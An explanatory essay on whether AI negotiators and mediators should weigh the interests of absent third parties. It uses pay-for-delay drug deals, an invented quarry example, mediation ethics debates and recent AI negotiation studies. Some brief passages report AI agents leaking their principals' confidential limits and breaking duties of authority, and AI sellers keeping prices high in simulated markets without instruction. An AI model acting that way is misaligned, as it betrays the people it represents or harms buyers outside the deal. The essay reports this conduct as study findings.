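# How AI Negotiators and Mediators Should Weigh the Interests of Absent Third Parties

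## Agreements that affect people outside the talks

In a negotiation, two or more parties look for terms that each prefers to having no agreement. The parties may be people, firms or governments, and they may speak for themselves or send a representative. A negotiator bargains for one principal, the person or organisation whose interests the negotiator is there to advance. A lawyer settling a client's claim is a negotiator, and so is an AI agent selling its owner's bicycle. A mediator works with all the parties, carrying messages, asking what each side needs and suggesting terms, but cannot impose an agreement. Mediators usually promise neutrality, which means favouring no party or outcome.

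An agreement needs only the consent of its parties, but it often affects other people. For example, divorcing parents decide where their children will live, or a town opens a school and the district next door loses pupils. Economists call these effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that an agreement places on people who did not consent to it. *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a larger case. In July 2021, the European Union accused Volkswagen and BMW of agreeing to delay technology that cuts diesel emissions. The delay lowered the two firms' production costs, but the public faced higher health spending and had fewer clean cars to choose from, and competing manufacturers lost money.

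AI systems now work as negotiators and as mediators, so somebody has to decide what instructions they carry about people who are not there.

### How to measure what a deal does

Negotiation theory measures gains and losses from the no-deal outcome, which is what each person gets if the talks fail. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Negotiation* gives the example of two people dividing a twelve-slice pizza. If they cannot agree, one gets four slices and the other gets two. If they agree, they share all twelve. Their joint gain is the six extra slices they get by agreeing. *Negotiation* argues for splitting those six equally, since neither person can obtain them alone, which leaves one with seven slices and the other with five.

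The calculation counts the extra six slices as new pizza. If they had come from a third person's plate, the joint gain would still be six, because it includes only what the negotiating parties gain.

A side payment is money or another benefit that one person gives another to get them to accept a deal or to compensate them for a loss it causes. Suppose the only workable deal gives the first person eleven slices and the second person one, but the second would have two slices without a deal. The second would refuse unless the first added enough cash to make up for the lost slice. Parties can also pay an outsider whom their agreement harms, but they do not have to do so to reach a deal, because the agreement does not need the outsider's signature.

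For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues propose separately measuring the results of any deal that affects outsiders for the parties, for the outsiders, and for everyone together. Most negotiation research has measured only the results for the parties.

### Who is absent

An absent party is a person, group or other being that an agreement affects but that has neither a seat nor a representative in the talks. A union member who stays at home during pay talks is not absent in this sense, because the union's negotiator represents them. According to Zhang and colleagues, one-way dependence sets absent parties apart. The parties in the talks need each other's consent, so each can hold out for something better, but an absent party depends on them and can't hold out because they don't need its consent.

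The reasons for absence vary, and so do the remedies. Some absent parties could attend, but nobody invited them. These might include a supplier shut out of a procurement contract or a neighbouring school district. Each has staff who could argue its case, and an invitation would end its absence, although the negotiating parties may have good reasons for not sending one.

Other absent parties are too scattered or too weak to organise. A medicine may have millions of buyers who do not know one another. Few of them will hear that two drug companies are in talks, so an open invitation to take part would miss most of them. If anyone speaks for them, it will be a regulator, a consumer group or some other body that has taken on the job.

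Future people, young children and animals cannot attend the talks, so they can only be represented by a proxy, someone who speaks for an absent party without having been chosen by it. A proxy may misjudge their interests, and those represented cannot correct the mistake.

One agreement can affect several kinds of third parties at once. The delay in diesel technology affected rival carmakers with legal departments, city residents with no common organisation, and infants among those residents.

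### Win-win deals with a loser

Teachers of negotiation have long urged parties to look for "integrative" agreements, in which people who care about different things trade concessions so that both come out ahead. In 1997 James Gillespie and Max Bazerman described a harmful variety called parasitic integration, in which both parties can truthfully report that they created value for each other, but their gain comes from people outside the talks.

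Settlements between drug companies can affect people outside the talks. *Pay-for-Monopoly?* (Rafiq and Bazerman, 2019) describes the usual sequence. One company sells a brand-name drug under patent, and another prepares a cheap generic copy that it says does not infringe the patent. The brand-name company sues, and the two settle. The generic maker agrees to stay out of the market for some years, and the brand-name company pays it, usually by overpaying for something unrelated. US regulators first took such a case to court in 2001. Upsher-Smith had agreed to hold back its version of the drug K-Dur for most of the remaining life of Schering-Plough's patent, and Schering-Plough had paid it $60 million for five other products. Bayer paid Barr Pharmaceuticals $398 million in a similar settlement over the antibiotic Cipro.

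Both firms gain from these deals because a single seller can keep the price high and earn more than two competitors would earn between them. The extra profit comes from patients and insurers, and the firms share it through the side payment. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2010 that such settlements cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year.

Expert witnesses for the drug companies have argued that a settlement can benefit consumers too, because a patent holder afraid of losing in court might accept an earlier date for the generic's arrival than a trial would have produced on average. Rafiq and Bazerman accept that this could happen but argue that it seldom will, because shareholders can spread their own risks and do not want large firms to be so cautious, and because the date would move in consumers' favour only if the brand-name firm were more cautious than its rival. In *FTC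 v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court took neither side outright and told lower courts to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits in each case. Much of the dispute is about when the generic would have arrived if the firms had fought on, which is the consumers' own no-deal outcome. Nobody can call a deal parasitic without some estimate of that date, and the firms usually know the most about it.

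The harm can also be hard to see. *Dealmaking*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, recounts how Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to Ovation, a smaller company. Merck kept making the drugs under contract, and Ovation raised their prices at least tenfold. Both companies profited, and Merck avoided the bad publicity of raising the prices itself. Bazerman, who by then was writing of "parasitic value creation", ran an experiment with three colleagues modelled on the sale. Participants judged a price rise after a sale more leniently than a much smaller rise by the original owner. Only those who saw the two versions side by side recognised the problem with the sale.

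### What AI negotiators and mediators do now

In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants then rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and their scores were close to the balanced midpoint of 4.

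Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with weaker agents did not notice, and average fairness ratings were almost the same for deals by the stronger model (4.05) and the weaker one (4.06).

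Anthropic asked only participants about fairness and satisfaction, and measured nothing about anyone outside the deals. This hardly matters for second-hand snowboards and a bag of ping-pong balls, since few outsiders stood to lose. The same survey would be much less informative about a market with larger side effects. Schering-Plough and Upsher-Smith would presumably have rated their settlement fair. If owners cannot tell that their own agent has done badly, people who never see the deal are even less able to find out how it harmed them.

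AI mediation is less advanced in practice. The Program on Negotiation's undated overview, *AI Mediation*, describes it as not yet the norm. Most of the tools it covers assist a human mediator by sorting documents, suggesting questions or predicting whether a party will accept an offer. In one lease dispute, a landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree to accept it if they stayed deadlocked. They chose to go back to bargaining instead and settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000.

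*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated six multi-party cases from Harvard teaching materials, with a language model playing the participants and an AI mediator deciding when to speak and what to say. A second AI model scored consensus, or how closely the participants agreed with one another, from the transcript. In the hardest setting, where all the participants held firmly to their own interests, consensus rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed around theories of mediation and by 7.01% with a generic one. In one case, a drug maker and a health insurer are deadlocked over discounts and over the drug's place on the insurer's list of covered medicines. Patients who need the drug have a large stake in both, but the consensus score would rise just as much whether the agreed terms helped or hurt them.

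*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with real people. The scenario is a dispute between an online seller and a buyer who expected a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and received a generic one. The researchers showed 106 raters an intervention by GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and one by a novice human mediator, without saying which was which. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's. In the second study, of 98 live disputes with human mediators, disputants had better outcomes, measured by whether they settled and felt satisfied, when their mediator behaved more as an AI model would have.

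One issue in the jersey dispute is whether the buyer will take down a negative review of the seller. Later shoppers rely on such reviews. If a mediator gets the buyer a refund in exchange for deleting an accurate review, the dispute ends, but those shoppers have less information about the seller. By the measures Hale and colleagues describe, this would count as a success.

### The quarry deal

In an invented example of this conflict, a quarry firm wants to dig and needs the town council's agreement. A village downstream, whose water the quarry would affect, has no representative in the talks. The firm and the council are considering three plans. Every figure in the table is a gain or loss compared with no deal.

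| Plan | Quarry firm | Town council | Joint gain of the parties | Downstream village | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X: full pit, no water treatment | 60 | 40 | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| Y: full pit with water treatment | 45 | 35 | 80 | −10 | 70 |
| Z: smaller pit | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Adding these figures together requires a single scale for the firm's profit and the village's dirty water, which real cases rarely have. The firm and the council both do best under plan X, so neither has any reason to push the other towards Y or Z, and a mediator who looks only at how satisfied the two of them are will help them sign X. If the mediator also counts the village, Y has the largest total of the three plans, at 70, and X has the smallest, at 20.

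People disagree about what an AI system in these talks should do about the village. Some think it should serve only the firm and the council, within fixed limits such as the law. Others think a mediator should be accountable for how the agreement treats absent people, even though they are not its clients. A third view is that an AI negotiator or mediator should count every affected interest, including the village's losses as well as the gains of the firm and the council.

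## The case for serving only the parties, within fixed limits

On the first view, an AI mediator in the quarry talks should help the firm and the council reach any lawful agreement they both want, and an AI negotiator should get its principal the best lawful terms available. Neither should bargain on the village's behalf. People who hold this view can still care about the village, but they think protecting it is a job for legislators, regulators and courts. They argue that a mediator or negotiator that takes on this job will serve the parties badly and may not help the village much.

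### Why mediators promise neutrality

The fullest argument that mediators should serve only the parties is decades older than AI mediation. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind, a scholar of planning and public disputes, argued that mediators of environmental disputes should answer for the effects of agreements on people outside the talks. That year Joseph Stulberg replied in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* that anyone who accepted this duty would no longer be a mediator. Stulberg had mediated public-sector pay talks, and his argument starts from how such talks work.

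A mediator can help negotiating parties by learning what each side hides from the other, such as its real priorities, the trades it would accept and when it is ready to make concessions. Suppose a bargaining team disagrees internally about one of its demands but does not want the other side to know. If the team confides in the mediator, the mediator can argue in front of both sides for dropping the demand, and the team can give way without embarrassment.

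Stulberg thinks parties confide like this only in a mediator who is neutral, keeps secrets and cannot insist on a result. Otherwise they will be as guarded with the mediator as they are with each other. In the quarry talks, water treatment would reduce the firm's gain by 15, the difference between plans X and Y. The firm might admit to a neutral mediator that it could accept that loss in return for some concession from the council. Admitting this to a mediator who openly favoured water treatment would be unwise, so the firm might say instead that treatment would make the project unviable. That mediator would know less than a neutral one about what the village could get.

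Susskind had written approvingly of mediators "with clout", including a congressman named Wirth, who mediated a dispute over the Foothills water treatment project after publicly backing a position one party held. Stulberg accepts that Wirth got a settlement, but suspects that the parties kept things from Wirth and that some saw a chance to trade environmental points for unrelated political favours. If the settlement depended on Wirth's power, it would last only as long as his career.

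One experiment gives some idea of how much negotiators gain by confiding in an AI intermediary. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 American adults negotiate in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In randomly chosen pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes and drafted a replacement for the deal they had just made, which took effect only if both accepted it. Yang and Nyarko call the model an information fiduciary because it hears each side's secrets and must not use them against the side that shared them, so it owes duties to both buyer and seller.

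Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs without the AI, and people with the AI rated their deals as fairer. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The model mostly added practical terms that people had forgotten, such as when payment was due and who would handle the transfer.

Yang and Nyarko think the timing helped people to open up. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come simply from having a second conversation, which the other pairs did not have, and from being told in the instructions that the AI would look for win-win improvements.

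The experiment shows that an AI can serve two opposed parties at once, at least in a small sale between strangers. It supports Stulberg less than it appears to, because Yang and Nyarko asked only the buyer and the seller about the results and did not test an AI that also had a duty to somebody outside the sale. Stulberg predicts that people would tell such an AI less. That prediction is reasonable and would be fairly easy to test.

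### What a mediator can know, and who gave the mediator the job

Stulberg's next objection would hold even if everyone confided freely. A mediator, he writes, "cannot deal with absent parties", because the mediator does not know who they are, what they would have said or what matters most to them. He also thinks that solutions depend on who takes part. People learn what they can accept during talks, so nobody can study the absent parties and work out what a negotiation with them would have produced.

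The quarry example hides this problem by setting the village's loss at −80, a figure a real mediator would not have. Some villagers might want clean water above all else, others might prefer cash or jobs at the quarry, and a mediator who guessed wrong could lose the parties' goodwill over something the village did not want. To do better, according to Stulberg, a conscientious mediator would need to know every technical option, the values and preferences of everyone the dispute affects, and the forecasts of jobs, taxes and population under each plan. An AI could gather far more of this information than a mediator could in 1981. How much of the objection still holds therefore depends on how well an AI can represent people who are absent.

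Stulberg argues that even a mediator who somehow knew the best outcome for everybody would have no authority to block any other. The parties invited the mediator to help with their dispute, and the public did not elect the mediator. Susskind had pointed out that environmental agreements can permanently close off options, but Stulberg replies that ordinary agreements do this too. A wage settlement for bus workers may hold back public transport, put more cars on the road and make the air dirtier, yet few people think a labour mediator should reject the wage on those grounds. In Stulberg's view, giving mediators that power would let "philosopher-kings" into other people's affairs.

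The worry is greater with AI because a company whose model mediated thousands of disputes would apply a single view of the public interest to all of them, while a human mediator with strong opinions influences only the disputes they handle.

Stulberg thinks that when mediation would serve the parties but harm the public, people should use a different procedure, such as a lawsuit, legislation or a referendum, and should make that choice before mediation begins. He thinks making the mediator guard the public interest would turn mediation into something closer to arbitration, in which an outsider imposes a decision.

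This answer depends on how well the other procedures work. Someone has to start a lawsuit or call for a referendum, and the people with most reason to do so may not hear of the deal in time, partly because mediators keep what they learn confidential. Stulberg also considers a mediator who announces at the start that he will withdraw, and perhaps criticise the parties in public, if their deal harms outsiders too much. He sees nothing wrong with offering that service if the parties accept it, but he objects to calling it mediation. This is a large concession for AI developers, because it leaves them free to build such a system as long as users know what they are getting.

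Even a neutral mediator pays some attention to outsiders, because part of the job is to make sure an agreement will work. The mediator should therefore press the parties to think about anyone outside the talks who could block it. If the village could get plan X stopped in court, a good mediator would say so, and the firm and the council might well settle on Y or Z. Stulberg would not require the mediator to bring up the village if it had no such power, even though the villagers would lose 80 under plan X either way. Their protection here comes from their power to block an agreement, which absent parties often lack and future people lack entirely.

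Stulberg expects the mediator to object when a deal is bad enough, as when an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should ask the two sides whether the policy is legal, whether they could accept it as a general principle, whether their own members and the authorities would let it stand, and whether it is really in their interest. If they still want it, the mediator may walk away, but does so as a private person with a conscience, much like a soldier who receives an appalling order. An AI mediator has no private life outside its role. Its developer has to decide beforehand, through a written rule or training, which deals it will walk away from, whereas Stulberg could leave that decision to the mediator's conscience.

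### Neutral about terms, but not about who takes part

Thirty-one years later, Stulberg defended neutrality again in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (2012), with more weight on the fairness of the process. He distinguished neutrality from impartiality, which means applying the same rules to everyone in the same position. Suppose a tenant withholds rent because the landlord painted the walls white instead of blue. A mediator who tells the tenant to pay because the law requires it is impartial if they would tell any other tenant the same, but they are not neutral, because they have decided how the dispute should end. A neutral mediator might help the two find a different bargain, in which the tenant paints the flat blue, pays to have it repainted before leaving, and owes no back rent.

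The professional codes require less than Stulberg does. He regrets that the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, the leading American code, require impartiality but do not mention neutrality, and that the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law for US states, does not mention it either. A mediator who pressed every polluter to meet the same published standard could therefore comply with the code but fail Stulberg's test. The Act defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation", which probably excludes software.

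Family mediation is the hardest case for Stulberg's position, because the outsiders are so close to the parties. He objects to a mediator who insists that a divorcing father pay at least the minimum in the official child-support guidelines. He would let the mediator ask the father why the guidelines should not govern what he pays, but leave the decision to the parents. Yet the money is for a child, who takes no part in the mediation and did not agree to give any of it up.

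American standards for family and divorce mediation lean the other way. They tell mediators to help parents work out how to promote their children's best interests, and to take suitable steps where they suspect abuse. The parents still choose the terms, but the mediator must raise the children's interests even if the parents don't want to. American courts can also reject parents' agreements on child support. Stulberg's case for a neutral mediator is strongest here, where a judge can protect the child afterwards, but most commercial deals have no such judge.

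Stulberg sets six conditions for a just mediation. The parties must be able to choose freely, must have adequate information and may not sign away their basic freedoms. People with deeply opposed values must be able to take part. The other two conditions help outsiders. The parties must in principle be able to make their agreement public, which rules out deals such as off-the-books pay that work only because everyone else obeys the rules. The process must also allow people affected by the outcome to participate.

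One of Stulberg's examples shows how far he would take this last condition. Landowners are shooting wolves that roam onto farmland, environmental and animal-rights groups are protesting, and officials ask him to mediate talks among government agencies only. They say everyone else already has a voice through the government. He would press them on that claim and suggest public sessions or some way of collecting comments. If they refused, and he thought his involvement would deny others any meaningful say, he would turn the job down, even if the officials then hired someone else.

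Other mediators may set different limits. In a Paris Metro strike, a mediator might well invite passengers' groups and local businesses. During the 2011 basketball lockout in the United States, Oklahoma City's chamber of commerce estimated that each lost home game cost $1.3 million, but American labour law limits bargaining to the employer and the union. Stulberg thinks reasonable mediators could either work within that system or refuse to.

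Once a mediator has accepted the job, however, Stulberg does not allow them to steer the parties towards particular terms, even to make up for someone's absence. An AI mediator built on his principles would ask, before the quarry talks began, why the village was not there, and might decline to continue without it. But if the mediator did continue, it would help the firm and the council sign plan X. Stulberg argues that mediation lets people take responsibility for their own decisions, and that a mediator who steers them takes that away. This is a strong reason for letting the firm and the council decide matters that concern only them, but a much weaker one for letting them decide about the village's water.

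Stulberg accepts some uncomfortable results. In one of his cases, a famous athlete assaults a nightclub patron who had racially abused him. The patron, who is in the United States illegally, sues. Stulberg says it would be unlawful for the athlete to pay him to drop criminal charges. But the athlete could pay an agreed sum and the patron could agree to leave the country. With the victim gone, a prosecutor might bring only a minor charge. Stulberg finds this perfectly acceptable and creative, though the public might object that the two men had bargained away its interest in prosecuting violence.

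### What a negotiator owes its principal

A negotiator has a simpler job than a mediator because it serves only one principal. American agency law, as the Restatement (Third) of Agency summarises it, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority the principal has given, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. Without these duties, few people could safely let someone else negotiate a sale or a salary for them, because they usually cannot watch the talks and often cannot tell afterwards whether a better deal was available.

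Loyalty also makes an agent's performance easier for the principal to check. Suppose the quarry firm's agent came back with plan Z and a gain of 30, when X would have brought 60. An agent whose only duty was to the firm would have to explain the missing 30, but one that could also weigh the village's interests could always cite them as the reason. The firm could not easily tell whether the agent had been generous to the village or had bargained badly.

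AI agents do not yet keep even the simple duties reliably. *Faithful Delegates?* (Dylan Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models in 1,435 simulated negotiations each, over matters such as refunds, bills and second-hand sales. Each model bargained for a simulated person, who set a limit it must not go below and listed facts or documents it had to protect. In 48% of the 13,755 agreements, the model broke a duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. In one, an internet provider had offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that she would settle for $145 or more, and the provider paid exactly $145.

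The best model got the right result without a breach in 75% of its negotiations, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based program that Liu wrote with some inside knowledge of the test. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and his scripted opponents exploited every slip, which real opponents may not. Still, a developer whose agent cannot keep the secrets of the person it represents has good reason to fix that before adding duties to third parties.

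An agent can also do well on Liu's tests of loyalty without considering anyone outside the deal. The tests check only whether the agent protected its principal and, in a measure left out of the main score, whether it reported offers to the principal accurately. An agent that won plan X for the quarry firm, kept the firm's secrets and asked permission at the right moments would get full marks.

### Limits the law sets for outsiders' sake

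Defenders of this view accept that loyalty has limits. An agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and a human agent who injures someone on a principal's orders can be personally liable. The law also restricts deals in several ways that protect people who never signed them.

Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract to commit a crime or injure someone, and they may refuse to enforce other contracts that violate public policy. Loyalty gives a negotiator no reason to seek such a contract, since the principal could not rely on it.

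Price-fixing law protects buyers when competing sellers agree on what to charge. US law treats the agreement itself as illegal, whatever business reasons the firms offer, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Proving an agreement may be harder with AI sellers, which in some simulated markets have kept prices high without being told to.

The rule against inducing breach of contract protects someone who already has a contract. In the English case of *Lumley v Gye* (1853), the singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre, and Frederick Gye, who ran a rival opera house, persuaded her to sing for him. The court held that Lumley could sue Gye, although the two men had no contract with each other. If the council had a contract to supply the village with clean water, and the quarry firm knowingly persuaded it to break that contract, the village might have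 a similar claim.

In the example, though, the village has no contract, and plan X need not be criminal. The firm may have a permit for every litre it discharges. Stulberg's bus settlement is also legal, as are most deals that make things somewhat worse for a great many people. Whether these rules cover a harmful deal depends only partly on how much harm it does.

The law can also take years to address a harm. The Supreme Court ruled on payments to delay generic drugs twelve years after regulators first took such a deal to court. In the meantime, a negotiator who asked only whether the law clearly forbade such deals could have signed many of them. Other harms fall on people who cannot bring a claim, such as those in another country or those not yet born.

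Defenders reply that legislatures should fill these gaps, because they can hear evidence and voters can remove their members. They can add that one scrupulous agent achieves little. If the quarry firm's AI refused to negotiate plan X, the firm could switch to another that would, and the village would be no better off. That is a fair point about a single lawyer in a large city, but it is less convincing about AI. If a handful of companies supply most of the agents, the firm would find a shared rule hard to avoid, though the same concentration makes the philosopher-king objection serious.

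### What AI developers tell their models

Developers have already had to decide some of this. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude to help the people it works with or for, and society, without acting unsafely, unethically or deceptively. The document distinguishes principals, whom Claude serves, from other people whose interests Claude should only give weight to.

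Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but should not represent its interests. Most people would expect roughly the same of a decent human agent. The rule is fairly easy to follow because the other side is in the conversation and has someone to speak for it.

The constitution gives less definite guidance about people outside the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to take harm to third parties into account and to take particular care not to cause harm itself, but it also wants firm limits on how far Claude goes to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to deal with. Under Plan X, an agent that drafts the plan and argues for it is helping to pollute the village's water, while a mediator that says nothing about the village has only failed to prevent the pollution. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own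 lives, but that right does not cover what the firm and the council do to the village's water.

On the current web page for Claude's constitution, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on what the company intends for Claude, and admits that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. The constitution covers Claude's main general-access models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built only for negotiation might be one of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

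Anthropic may be working on something more detailed. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company, which declined to comment to the newspaper, had been asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client and still respect a reasonable outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article on the report, says Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It says the company is also weighing how often an agent should check back with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that the company is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. All of these reported efforts concern the client or the other side.

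The professional rules that Anthropic's researchers have cited as models also support serving the parties. Colliander reports that the researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their customers, and suggested that agents might need a licence and a test of whether they have understood their client.

Lawyers' rules go a little further. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer may not lie to the other side about important facts, but may bluff to some extent about what the client would accept. A lawyer also may not help a client commit a crime or fraud. When giving advice, a lawyer may raise moral and social considerations, so the quarry firm's lawyer could bring up the village with the firm and still negotiate plan X if the firm wanted it.

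The rules also let a lawyer break a client's confidence to prevent death or serious injury that is reasonably certain to happen. The official commentary gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water run a substantial risk of a life-threatening or debilitating disease. A lawyer for the quarry firm could therefore warn someone if plan X would expose the village to that risk, but would have to keep quiet if it would only make the water smell and kill the fish.

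## The case for making the mediator answer for absent parties

Brown (2000), in *Ethics in Environmental ADR*, found almost nothing in the rules for American lawyers to support arguing for the public's interests during the talks. (ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, means settling disputes outside the courts.) Brown concludes that if anyone raises those interests, it will have to be the mediator. Susskind (1981) had already given the mediator that job in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, the article Stulberg was answering.

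### Why pay talks are a poor model

American mediators inherited their test of success from disputes between employers and unions. A mediator has done well if both sides like the agreement and it holds. Susskind thinks this test works only because labour law has already settled who belongs in the talks. The law certifies one union to represent all the workers in a defined group, identifies the employer and obliges the two to bargain. Neither side wants a strike. Their contract runs out in a few years, so both know they will face each other again and can correct a mistake.

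Few of these conditions hold in a dispute over a dam or a quarry. There are usually more than two sides, and nobody has a list of them. An opponent may be happy for the talks to fail, since that stops the project. The parties may never bargain again, and the damage may outlast them. Susskind fears that the parties will waste natural resources by missing a better deal, endanger the health of people they overlooked, or leave later generations "environmental time bombs that cannot be defused". Informal settlements also tend to become a standard, so other towns may come under pressure to copy the terms.

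To get from these dangers to the mediator's duties, he borrows seven tests from the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. A good settlement looks fair to the community, reconciles the parties' interests well, fits established practice, sets a good precedent, comes quickly and cheaply, improves relations and wins willing compliance. Working back from these tests, Susskind gives environmental mediators three responsibilities:

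- People with a stake but no seat should have adequate representation and protection.
- The agreement should be as fair and stable as possible.
- The wider community should understand the agreement as the parties meant it, and it should set a useful precedent.

The last step needs more argument, because someone could accept all seven tests and still think that judging fairness to the community is a regulator's job. Susskind answers that elected officials ignore many of their constituents, and that environmentalists and developers each suspect the regulators of siding with the other. If so, telling the village to rely on its representatives, as Stulberg would, may not help it much. But mediators are not elected, so Susskind needs a way for the public to hold them to their duties.

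On a 2011 panel, published as *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012), Stulberg repeated his point that ordinary wage settlements also harm outsiders. General Motors and its union had just agreed to pay some workers on a lower scale, and Stulberg imagined the company threatening, in such talks, to move work from Michigan to Brazil. A plant closure is hard to reverse and hurts many people who have no part in the talks, yet he would give the mediator no duty to protect them. The example weakens Susskind's contrast between the two kinds of dispute, but it could equally suggest that labour mediators should pay more attention to outsiders. Susskind leaned toward that view, urging mediators who get their cases from family courts to question whether the courts include the right people.

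Stulberg also relied on legislators having publicly adopted the framework for labour talks. An AI mediator that accepts any dispute its users type in has no such framework, so its position is closer to that of Susskind's environmental mediator, even when the dispute is not about the environment.

### What the mediator would have to do

In the quarry talks, Susskind's mediator would first work out who has a stake, then help the village find someone to speak for it. If the villagers could not follow the technical evidence, he would want public money to pay for an adviser, and for meetings where their representative could consult them. The mediator might also coach a weaker party in bargaining. At least some sessions would be open to the public and the press, though most public-sector mediators at the time preferred to avoid reporters until the parties had settled. Susskind objected less to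 closed meetings when public hearings on the agreement would follow.

The mediator would also get the parties to agree on how far ahead to count costs, which can decide the outcome. Suppose the pollution from the quarry reaches the village only after fifty years. If the parties look twenty years ahead, they will count no harm. If they look fifty years ahead but discount future losses by 5% a year, the village's loss of 80 under plan X shrinks to about 7. Plan X then totals 93 and beats plan Y's 79. Brown quotes two legal scholars, Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro, who object that a high discount rate biases such calculations against future generations. The firm and the council have no reason to raise this objection, so the mediator would have to.

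After that, the parties would weigh costs and benefits together, negotiate compensation, check that the bargain was legal and affordable, and find ways to hold one another to it. A side payment to the village would therefore be on the agenda from the start.

If all this failed, the mediator could leave. Susskind thinks a mediator should probably withdraw when any party wants an agreement that would be unjust to someone else, present or absent. Stulberg also lets a mediator leave, but only as a matter of personal conscience, whereas Susskind considers it part of the job. In Susskind's view, a mediator who stayed to help finish plan X would have done the job badly.

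Thirty years later, Susskind described a more modest role. In the discussion that Mayer and colleagues published, he said a mediator cannot represent absent interests but can ask whether a missing group might block the deal, suggest that someone else sit in, or take a draft to outsiders and bring back their reactions. Stulberg asked about a fourteen-year-old who did not want to take part in her parents' divorce mediation. Susskind said he would suggest a guardian ad litem, someone appointed to look after a child's interests in a legal case. If both parents refused, his only way to insist would be to leave.

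This falls well short of ensuring that the child is "adequately represented and protected", as his 1981 article required. But it is much easier to turn into instructions for an AI mediator, because a developer can check whether the mediator asked a question and circulated a draft.

### Finding out who is missing

Mediators of public disputes now have a standard method for identifying who should take part, called a stakeholder assessment or conflict assessment. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building*, a summary of a 1999 handbook that Susskind edited with two colleagues, describes the steps. The convenor, the body that wants the talks, hires a neutral assessor. Together they list the obvious interests, and the assessor interviews people from each one in confidence. The assessor also interviews anyone those people name who could contribute to an agreement or block it. The assessor then drafts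 a report, setting out each group's concerns without saying who raised them, proposing an agenda, timetable and budget, and recommending whether to hold talks. Everyone interviewed can comment before the assessor finishes the report.

In a lecture in *Microskills for Facilitative Leaders*, Susskind describes the product of the assessment as a grid, with groups down the side and their interests across the top. He says the only way to fill it in is to talk to lots of people. The method is still in use. The Toda Peace Institute's *Process Design Pathways Towards Deliberative Dialogue to Transform Conflict* (2026) recommends a similar "consultative assessment" as the basis for inclusive talks in divided societies.

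If the main groups agree to meet, they check whether anyone else's absence would damage the talks' credibility. A scattered group can meet separately to choose a spokesperson by a large majority, such as 65%. The participants may invite a proxy for a group that cannot do this, such as future generations.

The Consensus Building Institute, which Susskind founded, reviewed more than 40 assessment reports (CBI 2008). Each drew on between 10 and 198 interviews and cost between $2,000 and $150,000. Many did not recommend mediation. In most cases the sponsor was one of the main stakeholders, and it hired the assessor and suggested the first people to interview. If the quarry firm were the sponsor, its first list might lead only to people who wanted the quarry. Asking each person for more names helps, but it can still miss people whom nobody on the list knows or wants to mention.

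A company can include local residents in a negotiation and still leave out important interests. Brown describes Project XL, an American programme that let factories depart from some environmental rules in return for better results overall. Under it, Intel negotiated a five-year agreement with regulators and five local residents for a semiconductor site in Chandler, Arizona. All five residents already belonged to an Intel advisory panel and came from a community that valued Intel's contribution to the local economy. Two environmental groups with wider concerns criticised the agreement, and Intel was not receptive when such groups asked for legally enforceable pollution limits. An assessor might have found these critics but could not have made Intel negotiate with them.

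The rule for proxies has a similar weakness. Under *A Short Guide to Consensus Building*, every other participant must agree to have a proxy and to who it will be. This keeps the parties negotiating, but it would let the quarry firm veto a spokesperson for the village's unborn children. The guide is also less strict about precedent than the 1981 article, noting that reluctant groups join more readily if everyone agrees that the deal will not set a precedent. Writing in Boston Review after about twenty years of environmental mediation, Susskind still listed precedent and proxies for future generations among the unanswered questions.

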